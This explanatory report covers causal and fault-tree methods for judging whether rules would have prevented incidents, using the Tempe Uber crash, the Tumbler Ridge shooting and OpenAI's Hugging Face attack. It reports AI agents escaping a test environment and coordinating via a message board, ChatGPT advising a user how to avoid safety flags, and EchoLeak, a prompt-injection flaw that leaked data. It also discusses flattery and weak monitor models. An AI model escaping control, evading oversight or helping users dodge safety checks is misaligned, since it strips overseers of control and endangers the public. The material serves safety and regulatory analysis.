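OpenAI received bad publicity in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused it of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by not following its own safety framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May that committed it to rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control, with precautions attached to each rating. OpenAI then released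 a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these ratings.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control. Anyone can confirm that the ratings are missing, but whether their absence breaks the law depends on how binding the May document is. In August, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had called it "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53.

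If the accusation is right, it is relevant to the Hugging Face attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. A high rating for loss of control in June would have triggered extra precautions before the attack. But OpenAI rates its own models, and a company that believed its test environment was secure might well have given GPT-5.6 Sol a low rating.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Some rules work only if a third party acts on what the company does. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) counted 27 wounded.

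OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, and staff had reviewed and banned it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" the company required before calling the police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some safety staff had wanted to call them. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. CTV News' *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response investigation* reported that the RCMP, the national police force, learned of both accounts from the FBI on 15 February.

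No Canadian law clearly required OpenAI to notify anyone. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) contrasts this with the law for banks, which must flag suspicious transactions, and health workers, who must report dangerous patients. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The but-for test requires the stronger claim that a call would have prevented it.

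#### Whether OpenAI would have called

Whether the imagined law would have led to a call depends largely on its threshold. If it copied OpenAI's own standard of credible and imminent planning, reviewers who honestly applied that standard would still not have called. The families' lawyers dispute that the decision was an honest application of the standard. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denying that "political" or "public relations" considerations played any part. If the lawyers are right, even a law with the same threshold might have produced a call, by taking the choice away from executives.

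With a lower threshold, OpenAI would probably have called the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had since relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, means and time, and that it would now refer the June account to the police. She wrote with hindsight, but her statement is unusually direct evidence of what a company would have done under a different standard.

The law's start date matters too. OpenAI changed its criteria some months before the letter but after it had banned the account, and it did not refer the account to the police before the shooting. A law that took effect in late 2025 would probably have helped only if it had made companies reconsider old cases. After the shooting, the AI minister asked OpenAI to reconsider the past year's flagged messages, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

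#### What the police would have done

The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that officers had visited the home several times over several years because of mental health concerns and had detained the shooter for assessment more than once. They had seized guns from the home a couple of years earlier but returned them after a successful court petition.

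A call would arguably have changed little, because the police had already tried the obvious measures on better evidence than a chat log. But the earlier visits concerned mental health, while the chats described shooting people, and together they might have justified firmer action. Canadian law allows police to seize guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to think that someone's possession of them endangers that person or others. A judge can then ban the person from having guns for up to five years. The other main option, a 30-day emergency order, would have expired long before February.

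Even a search in June 2025 might have missed the weapons. Police said they had never before seized either of the two guns they believed Van Rootselaar used, and they did not know where the main one used at the school came from. If it entered the house after June, only a lasting ban or repeated checks could have made a difference. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* reported that police found insecurely stored firearms at the home after the shooting. Police can seize guns for bad storage alone, so they might have removed some on an earlier visit if the guns were already there.

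The second account would have given the police more to act on. Mark Follman of *Mother Jones*, who reviewed large parts of the chats, told Vennavally-Rao that the two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killings, and his report describes questions the shooter asked on the day of the attack about the timing of school shootings. But a duty to notify covers only what a company notices, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether its systems flagged the second account. Follman also reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to word requests to avoid being flagged. A duty to detect banned users who return might therefore have mattered more than a duty to call the police.

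A law would also have led to many other calls. The lower the threshold, the more reports police would receive about people who were never going to hurt anyone, and the less time they would have for each. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be more open rather than be required to report users, partly to protect privacy. The lawyer Kyla Lee took the other side in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, arguing that if the problem was that no call was made, the province should require such calls instead of spending years suing.

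OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss the families' suits so that they can be heard in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the case involves "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". That argument was about where to hold the trial, but the same institutions would have had to act on a call. The best evidence of how they would have responded is what the RCMP did with similar tips in 2025: how often officers visited, how often they searched for guns, and how often a judge stopped the guns from being returned.

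## Reconstructing the causes of an incident

The third link holds if the changed action would have broken the sequence of causes. A lock on the shed door would not have stopped the thief if he came in through the window. An analyst therefore has to work out what happened, in what order and why, before asking where a rule would have made a difference. Transport investigators have long experience of this work, and one of their cases involved an AI system.

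On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) ranges from the last seconds before the impact to federal policy.

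### A timeline with a question at each event

The simplest method is to list the events in order and apply the but-for test to each one. The times should come from records where possible. The Tempe operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her log unusual events. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

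| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
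| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

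The braking settings made this worse. Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limit allowed, the software waited a second, without alerting the operator, to check the hazard or let her take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would trigger extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the car still could not avoid a collision within the limit after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

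The NTSB's report contains evidence on three but-for questions, including whether an attentive operator would have avoided the crash. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was in view 243 feet ahead. The NTSB calculated that full braking begun within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The 1.9-second figure is cautious, because a car braking at 0.92 g needs only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph.

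Another question is whether Volvo's own emergency braking would have worked if it had not switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

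The last question is whether better software would have been enough to prevent the crash. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 version, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This evidence is weaker because Uber had revised the software knowing which crash it needed to avoid.

A rule that brought about any one of these changes would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But the timeline doesn't explain why all three safeguards were missing, and a rule would have had to address those reasons.

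### Layered models

Layered models sort causes by their distance from the accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) summarises one used in aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels. In the Tempe crash, the unsafe act was the operator watching her phone. The preconditions included a long, uneventful trip with the software driving. At the supervisory level, managers rarely checked the footage from the camera facing her. The organisational influences included the company's wish to run more test cars.

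The levels lead an analyst to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. However, they do not show how one level was supposed to control the next, and they stop at the organisation, which leaves no place for a regulator. That is a serious gap for anyone testing a rule.

### CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a method for analyzing accidents that includes the regulator's role. The method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), treats an accident as a failure of control, and investigators using it identify who was meant to control what. Leveson describes it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), and the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* give the steps.

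1. Name the hazard and the condition that people had to maintain to keep it from causing harm.
2. Describe the physical events and the controls that failed to stop them.
3. Start with whoever controlled the process directly, then move up, adding each person or organisation needed to explain the failures already found.
4. For each of them, record their responsibilities, what they did, the circumstances in which they did it, and what they wrongly believed.

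The slides apply the method to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in 2006 after the crew used the wrong runway for takeoff at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew believed they were on the right runway. Their airport chart did not show recent construction, and the airline had received a notice about the changes by fax, but it wasn't in the flight's paperwork. The airport authority believed that following federal guidelines made the airport safe enough, and the last three federal inspections had found the airport fully compliant. The rules applied and the airport obeyed them, but they didn't require enough to prevent the crash.

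The NTSB did not use CAST to analyze the Tempe crash, but its report contains most of the information needed for a CAST analysis. The condition to maintain was that the car should not hit anyone even when the experimental software failed, which everyone expected to happen sometimes.

| Controller | Meant to control | What it did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The car, whenever the software failed | Looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving | The software rarely needed her, and managers rarely checked |
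| Uber's test division | Operators and safeguards | Cut crews from two to one and let Volvo's braking switch off | One operator per car allowed more cars, and the two braking systems conflicted |
| Arizona | Testing on its roads | Required no application or safety plan from Uber | Its few special conditions covered only cars with nobody inside |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicle safety | Invited voluntary safety reports and did not evaluate them | It regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers, but a test car blurs the division |

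The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her a performance award. Research on automation consistently finds that people watch a system less carefully the less often it fails. A ban on phones would have added nothing, because Arizona law already forbade drivers to watch video and Uber's policy forbade phone use. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking that policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others.

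About five months before the crash, after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier, Uber merged the jobs of two operators, one who watched the road and one who made notes on a laptop. The NTSB found that a second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It had let Volvo's automatic braking switch off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash, so a rule requiring the factory braking to stay on would have been workable, though it might have delayed the tests.

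Whether a state permit rule would have helped in Arizona depends on which state's rule Arizona had adopted. California required operators to monitor the car actively, but Uber's own instructions already required that. Pennsylvania published guidance after the crash, partly in response to it. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance asked for either a second operator or extra training for a single one, so Uber might still have used one operator. Every company testing in Pennsylvania when the NTSB finished its report used two. That suggests the guidance changed conduct, but the companies may have been reacting to Herzberg's death.

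By late 2019, only 16 developers had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety report, while 62 held California testing permits. Disabling Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required cars to have it.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the safety reports and evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require a testing application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to promote similar rules in other states, and Uber to finish building a safety management system.

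The NTSB's claims are weaker at the higher levels of this structure. It said an attentive operator "would likely" have had time to react, and that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. About state review, it said only that it can make testing safer, and it noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work. Citing the report as proof that a permit rule would have saved Herzberg therefore claims more than the NTSB did. Anyone making that claim would also have to show that reviewers would have objected to a single operator or asked for attention monitoring, and that Uber would have complied. Pennsylvania sent back all six of the applications it received for more information before approving them, which is some evidence for the claim.

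### Causes inside an AI agent

Uber's engineers could explain why their software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, because they had designed it to. AI agents built on language models carry out tasks by running code, browsing or sending messages, and what they do is seldom as easy to explain. Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of factor.

System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, training method, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Even the developer can find them hard to identify. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the flattery.

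Contextual factors are specific to the task: how the user described it, which tools the agent had, and what information it encountered, including hostile text. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe observable behaviour and do not assume that an agent has a humanlike mind.

Different causes call for different rules. Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters caught neither the instructions nor the leak, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for its user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A rule requiring developers to mark clearly which text comes from the user might fix confusion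 about the source of the instructions but do little if the model already knew they were malicious.

To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, including the model's written reasoning, and records of what the developer changed and when. They also need details of the agent's tools and permissions, and sometimes access to the same version of the model to rerun the incident. These records mostly describe the agent. Sidhu and colleagues add records of the organisation around it, such as who approved a design change, which risks managers accepted and how staff could raise concerns. An analyst needs these organisational records for the upper levels of a CAST analysis.

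Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored none for some customers under special agreements. If a harm came to light two months later, there might be little evidence left. The model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

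### What the Hugging Face investigators could not examine

The Hugging Face incident left plenty of records, but outsiders saw only some of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited the investigators back twice. It limited them to events within an 18-day period. The full report from METR (2026) also lists as out of scope earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

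The investigation therefore supports some counterfactuals much better than others. It shows in detail how the agents cooperated, which helps in judging whether a tighter test environment would have stopped them, but it shows much less about the people who were meant to control them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, noted that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board. To claim that a duty to escalate such sightings would have prevented the attack, one would need to know whom the team told and what they did about it, but the sighting came a month before the period the investigators could examine.

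The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators relied on AI to analyse them, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this could weaken their findings. Anything the models doing the analysis missed would also be missing from the timeline.

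There are reasons for confidence too. METR took no payment, and the investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations of this kind to have independent researchers ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training had produced them, and at OpenAI the training incidents were out of scope. At Tempe, by contrast, a public agency chose its own questions and criticised Uber, the state and the federal regulator, although it too depended on Uber for much of its data.

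When the records needed to establish part of the sequence of events are missing, an analyst should treat that part as unknown. Filling it in with the most likely story can make a rule look effective or useless without good evidence.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing how an incident ended makes the ending look more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes was. Those who were not told the result gave the British about a one in three chance of winning. Those who were told that the British won put the chance at more than one in two, although the rest of the passage was the same.

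Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments about safety in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group decided whether a city should pay for a bridge operator during the winter to reduce the risk of a flood, and 24% thought it should. Another group learned that the city had decided against it and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

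Anyone asking whether a rule would have prevented a known incident is in the same position as the second group. The missing precaution looks obvious, so they can easily assume that the rule would have led someone to take it. The MIT slides recommend assuming that people were trying to do a good job, then asking why their actions made sense to them. For the OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, that means finding out how many alerts they usually received and how many proved harmless.

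Relying on evidence that existed before the event also helps. Uber's training already prepared operators for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them, so the company could have foreseen the danger without hindsight. The danger of that particular stretch of road was less obvious. Ten years of crash records showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

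### Where to stop tracing causes back

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. The MIT slides warn against "root cause seduction", the belief that an accident has a single root cause, and say that analysts usually settle on operator error or a technical failure. Where the investigator stops can determine which rule looks like it would have prevented the incident.

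In its summary statement, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's weak safety management as contributing, and Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's poor oversight as further factors. It left out NHTSA, which it criticised at length elsewhere in the report. A reader who stops at the probable cause may call for a phone ban, which already existed. One who reads the whole statement may call for state permits, and only someone who reads the full report is likely to consider a federal rule.

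To test a particular rule, the analyst should trace the causes back at least to the earliest moment when the rule would have required something of someone, which is a less arbitrary place to stop. For a rule requiring two operators, that moment is autumn 2017, when Uber began to remove the second operator. For a permit rule, it is before Uber's first test on an Arizona road.

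## Fault trees, and where a rule would interrupt one

Better software, an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking could each have prevented the Tempe crash. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a harmful event down into the combinations of failures that can produce it. Engineers use one to work out which of these safeguards had to fail together, and how much safer the car would have been if a rule had restored one of them, because a timeline does not make this clear.

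Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). Boeing improved the method, and nuclear reactor analysts extended it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) described it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updates that handbook for spacecraft.

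### Gates and cut sets

An analyst builds the tree from the top down, starting with the harmful event, such as the theft of a bicycle from a shed. The thief has to get into the shed and find the bicycle unchained. These two events feed an AND gate, so the event above the gate happens only if every event below it happens. The thief can get in through an unlocked door or an open window, so these feed an OR gate, where one event is enough. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not divide further, are called basic events. NASA warns that analysts more often go into too much detail than too little. For example, a valve has over 100 parts, and nobody has good failure data for most of them.

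A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to produce the harmful event. The shed's fault tree has two: an unlocked door with an unchained bicycle, and an open window with an unchained bicycle. A rule requiring locks would interrupt only the first, while a rule requiring chains would interrupt both because each includes the unchained bicycle.

The handbook also inverts the tree to find the smallest groups of events whose absence would guarantee safety. For the shed, one group is the unchained bicycle alone, and another is the unlocked door together with the open window. Anyone who claims that a rule would have made a harm impossible has to show that it would have prevented every event in at least one of these groups.

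Probabilities combine differently at the two gates:

- **AND gate:** P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If A and B are independent, this is P(A) × P(B).
- **OR gate:** P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If the door is unlocked on 10% of nights and the window is open on 5%, and the two are independent, the thief can get in on 10% + 5% − 0.5% = 14.5% of nights. When the probabilities are small, analysts usually skip the subtraction and estimate the chance of the harmful event by multiplying the probabilities within each cut set and adding the products.

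### A tree for the Tempe crash

In the Tempe crash, the harmful event is a test car hitting a person crossing the road. In the simplest tree, this happens if the software fails to brake in time and the operator is not watching.

Suppose the software fails in 1% of such encounters and the operator is not watching in 20%. These probabilities, like all the others in this section's calculations, are invented. If the two events are independent, the car hits someone in 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of encounters, or one in 500.

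Suppose a rule requires a second operator, who is also inattentive 20% of the time. If the two operators' lapses are independent, the probability falls to 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. But if both are inattentive at once in 10% of encounters, it falls only to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The rule's benefit depends heavily on how often the operators lapse together.

### Common causes

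The 10% figure implies that once the driver has stopped watching, there is an even chance the second operator has stopped too. Engineers call a single reason for several failures a common cause. Two people in the same car share a long, uneventful route and software that seldom needs them. They may also distract each other by talking, or each may assume the other is watching.

The NTSB gives some reason to expect shared lapses. It had already found that drivers relied too much on automation in crashes at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. If automation itself makes people inattentive, it will tend to affect both people in the car.

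NASA's handbook shows how much common causes matter with a system that fails only if three identical parts all fail. Each part fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, all three parts fail together once in a billion uses. If 1% of failures come from a flaw that all the parts share, they fail together about once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 times as often. The handbook calls results of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", because they usually mean the analyst has missed a more likely way for the system to fail.

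A rule requiring an AI developer to have one model monitor another would raise the same problem. If the two models had similar training, the monitor might miss exactly the behaviour it was meant to catch.

A common cause can also affect both the software and the operator. Darkness, for instance, might hamper both the car's cameras and the person behind the wheel. Four days after the Tempe crash, at the same time of night, police drove the same car at 5 mph towards an officer standing in for Herzberg. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The driver expected to see someone, but the distance was so great that darkness alone is unlikely to explain why the operator missed Herzberg.

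### Placing rules on the tree

The simple tree leaves out operators who are watching but react too slowly. Suppose this happens in another 5% of encounters. The tree then becomes:

- **The car hits the person** (AND)
  - The software fails to brake in time: 1%
  - **The operator fails to prevent the collision** (OR)
    - The operator is not watching: 20%
    - The operator is watching but brakes too late: 5%

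There are now two cut sets, both of which include the software failure. The table compares several possible rules.

| Rule | Software fails, operator not watching | Software fails, operator too late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| File a safety plan that nobody reviews | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Two operators, both inattentive 10% of the time | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
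| Driver monitoring with an alarm | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |
| Keep factory emergency braking on, if it fails 20% of the time | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| No tests on public roads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ban removes the cut sets completely. Arizona's governor imposed one on Uber eight days after the crash.

The two-operator rule lengthens one cut set, because the second person now has to miss the danger as well. It does not help a driver who has already seen the danger and is slow to brake, since someone in the passenger seat can only shout a warning. The benefit also depends on the second operator's job, which at Uber had been to make notes on a laptop. A rule that required two people without requiring both to watch the road might have achieved less than the table suggests.

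Emergency braking weakens both cut sets because it can act whatever the operator is doing.

The figures in the driver-monitoring row are based on the assumption that an alarm cuts inattention from 20% to 5% but raises late reactions from 5% to 7%, because some operators look up too late to stop. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

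The timing of the chime would have mattered at Tempe. The operator looked down 6 seconds before the impact, and by the NTSB's cautious calculation, full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before it. That left 4 seconds for the chime to sound and the operator to react. If she needed 1.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake, a chime after 2 seconds would have been soon enough, but a chime after 3 seconds would have been too late. A rule that required only driver monitoring would have let Uber choose the delay.

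Monitoring might also have helped earlier. The operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break when she first drove along that stretch of road on the same trip. If she had done this on previous shifts, monitoring reports could have led her supervisor to retrain or replace her before the crash.

Filing a safety plan changes none of the basic events by itself. On 1 March 2018, Arizona had already introduced a filing rule for cars with nobody inside. Developers had to send the state a written statement within 60 days of starting tests, but the state had no process for checking it. The federal guidance on voluntary safety reports listed 12 topics, including cybersecurity and crashworthiness, but none of their titles mentioned the supervision of test operators. The NTSB wanted federal reviewers to check for adequate monitoring of operators. An analyst can place such a review on the tree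 by taking the benefit in the two-operator row and multiplying it by the chance that the review would have led Uber to restore the second operator.

The totals in the table describe many encounters. For a crash that has already happened, the analyst knows which basic events occurred and can treat them as certain. At Tempe, the software failed and the operator was not watching, so whether a two-operator rule would have prevented the crash depends on whether the second operator would have been watching. The probability of that is 80% if the lapses are independent and 50% if both operators are inattentive in 10% of encounters. A rule requiring emergency-braking drills might have made Uber's cars safer overall by reducing late reactions, but it would not have affected this crash.

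### How a rule can add new ways to fail

The table's ranking of emergency braking as the best choice short of a ban assumes that adding the braking does no harm. Uber had switched off Volvo's system partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's own. Suppose a rule had forced Uber to keep both systems on, and interference between the radars disabled both braking systems in 1% of encounters. The only safeguard left in those encounters would be the operator, who fails 25% of the time. This adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which brings the total to about 0.003, compared with 0.0025 without the rule. In this example, the rule helps only if interference disables both systems in fewer than about 0.8% of encounters.

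This example is pessimistic because Uber's software also used cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A rule could have avoided the danger if it gave companies time to change their radars' frequency, as Uber later did, but might not have if it took effect immediately.

A rule can also increase a harm that the tree leaves out, because each tree covers only one harmful event. For example, a rule against Uber's one-second braking delay might save pedestrians but lead other drivers to rear-end cars that brake unnecessarily. An analyst would need a separate tree for those collisions. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

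Record-keeping rules carry a similar risk. An operator working alone had to look away from the road to use Uber's tablet. A rule requiring operators to log every event as it happened would have given them more reasons to look down.

### Drafting trees with language models

Building a fault tree by hand is slow, and some researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) showed how language models could read reports of AI incidents and infer possible causes, which an analyst could then arrange in a causal tree. It was a four-week project for a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Mylius hoped the approach would let analysts collect causes across many past incidents, provided they allowed for the models' shortcomings.

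His next tool sorts incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. Mylius (2025) applied it to the whole AI Incident Database in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers at this kind of sorting. Such labels help researchers count incidents, but a fault tree also needs to show which failures had to occur together.

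*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026), a conference paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, proposes that a human analyst build the tree while a language model suggests further causes. This keeps a person responsible for the structure, but an analyst who relies on the suggestions may stop looking for causes the model missed.

A more basic difficulty is that public reports often omit the causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, had experts label 41 incidents with the AI system's goal, the methods it used and the technical causes of its failure. The experts marked just under half of the labels as "known" and the rest as "potential". The goals were nearly always known, and if all of them were, only about four in ten of the other labels were known. A language model that reads the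 same reports has no more facts to work with, so many of the basic events in its tree will be guesses, and so will any claim that a rule would have removed them.

### Where fault trees fit badly

Pumps and valves have a limited number of ways to fail, and engineers can often look up how frequently each occurs. There is no comparable source for how often an AI model will try to leave its test environment.

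Fault trees also treat every event as either happening or not. A tree for "the car hits someone" counts the three low-speed collisions in Volvo's simulations as failures, just like the real impact at 39 mph. The analyst can use "the crash kills someone" as the harmful event instead, but then has to estimate how likely a crash at each speed is to be fatal.

Many fault trees leave out the events that matter most for AI agents. NASA advises analysts to generally omit conditions that a component was not built for, and unforeseen human actions. It says that modelling such human actions would mean considering "an almost unlimited scope of actions". The same phrase fairly describes what an AI agent can do if it can write code and use the internet. After the Hugging Face attack, an analyst could easily draw a tree that included agents cooperating through a message board, but it is much less clear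 that anyone would have included this before the attack.

Fault trees also handle feedback poorly, because they run in one direction, from causes to the harmful event. Suppose Uber had improved its software so that it failed in 0.1% of encounters instead of 1%. With inattention still at 20%, the simple tree predicts a collision in 0.02% of encounters. But if the rarer failures made operators less attentive and inattention rose to 50%, the actual rate would be 0.05%, two and a half times as high. An analyst can update the tree once someone has measured the new inattention rate, but the tree would not have predicted the change.

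Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a relative of CAST that is applied before an accident to find ways control could become unsafe. He used it instead of breaking AI systems into separate components because the dangers often come from how the parts interact.

This fits the Hugging Face attack better. The agents were copies of only two models, so their failures were far from independent, and they influenced one another through their messages. A fault tree is still useful for the fixed equipment and procedures around the agents, such as the barriers around the test environment and the instructions to staff who receive an alert. A rule requiring staff to stop a test after an alert would change one clear event in the tree. A rule that closed one of the agents' routes out is harder to place, because agents still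 pursuing the same goal may look for another.

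## Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The fourth link fails if the harm would have come by another route, as when the thief finds the shed door locked and climbs through the window. This can happen in several ways. In overdetermination, two or more causes act together, each sufficient to produce the harm. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, gives the standard legal example, in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In pre-emption, one cause produces the harm before another can, as when a thief takes the bicycle at midnight and a second thief comes for it at two. In displacement, someone who finds one route closed switches to another tool, place or target.

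The distinction affects what an investigator can find. The other fire and the rival thief existed on the day, so they may have left traces. Displacement would have happened only if the rule had closed the original route, so even a perfect reconstruction of the incident would not include it.

The but-for test fails when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. If two people set separate fires and either fire would have burned down the house, then under the test neither fire caused the loss, and each person can escape blame by pointing to the other. AI systems can create the same problem. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without any explicit coordination. If enough sellers used such software, prices would have stayed high without any one seller's algorithm, so no seller's algorithm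 would count as a cause under the test.

### The NESS test

One repair is the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), which Wright (1985) developed in *Causation in Tort Law* from an idea of the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause of a harm if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held beforehand and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without it.

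For the house, one such set might be the northern fire, dry weather, and a wind blowing towards the house. Without the northern fire, the other conditions are not enough to burn the house, so that fire was a cause. The same reasoning works for the southern fire. The test avoids the but-for problem because neither fire's set has to include the other fire.

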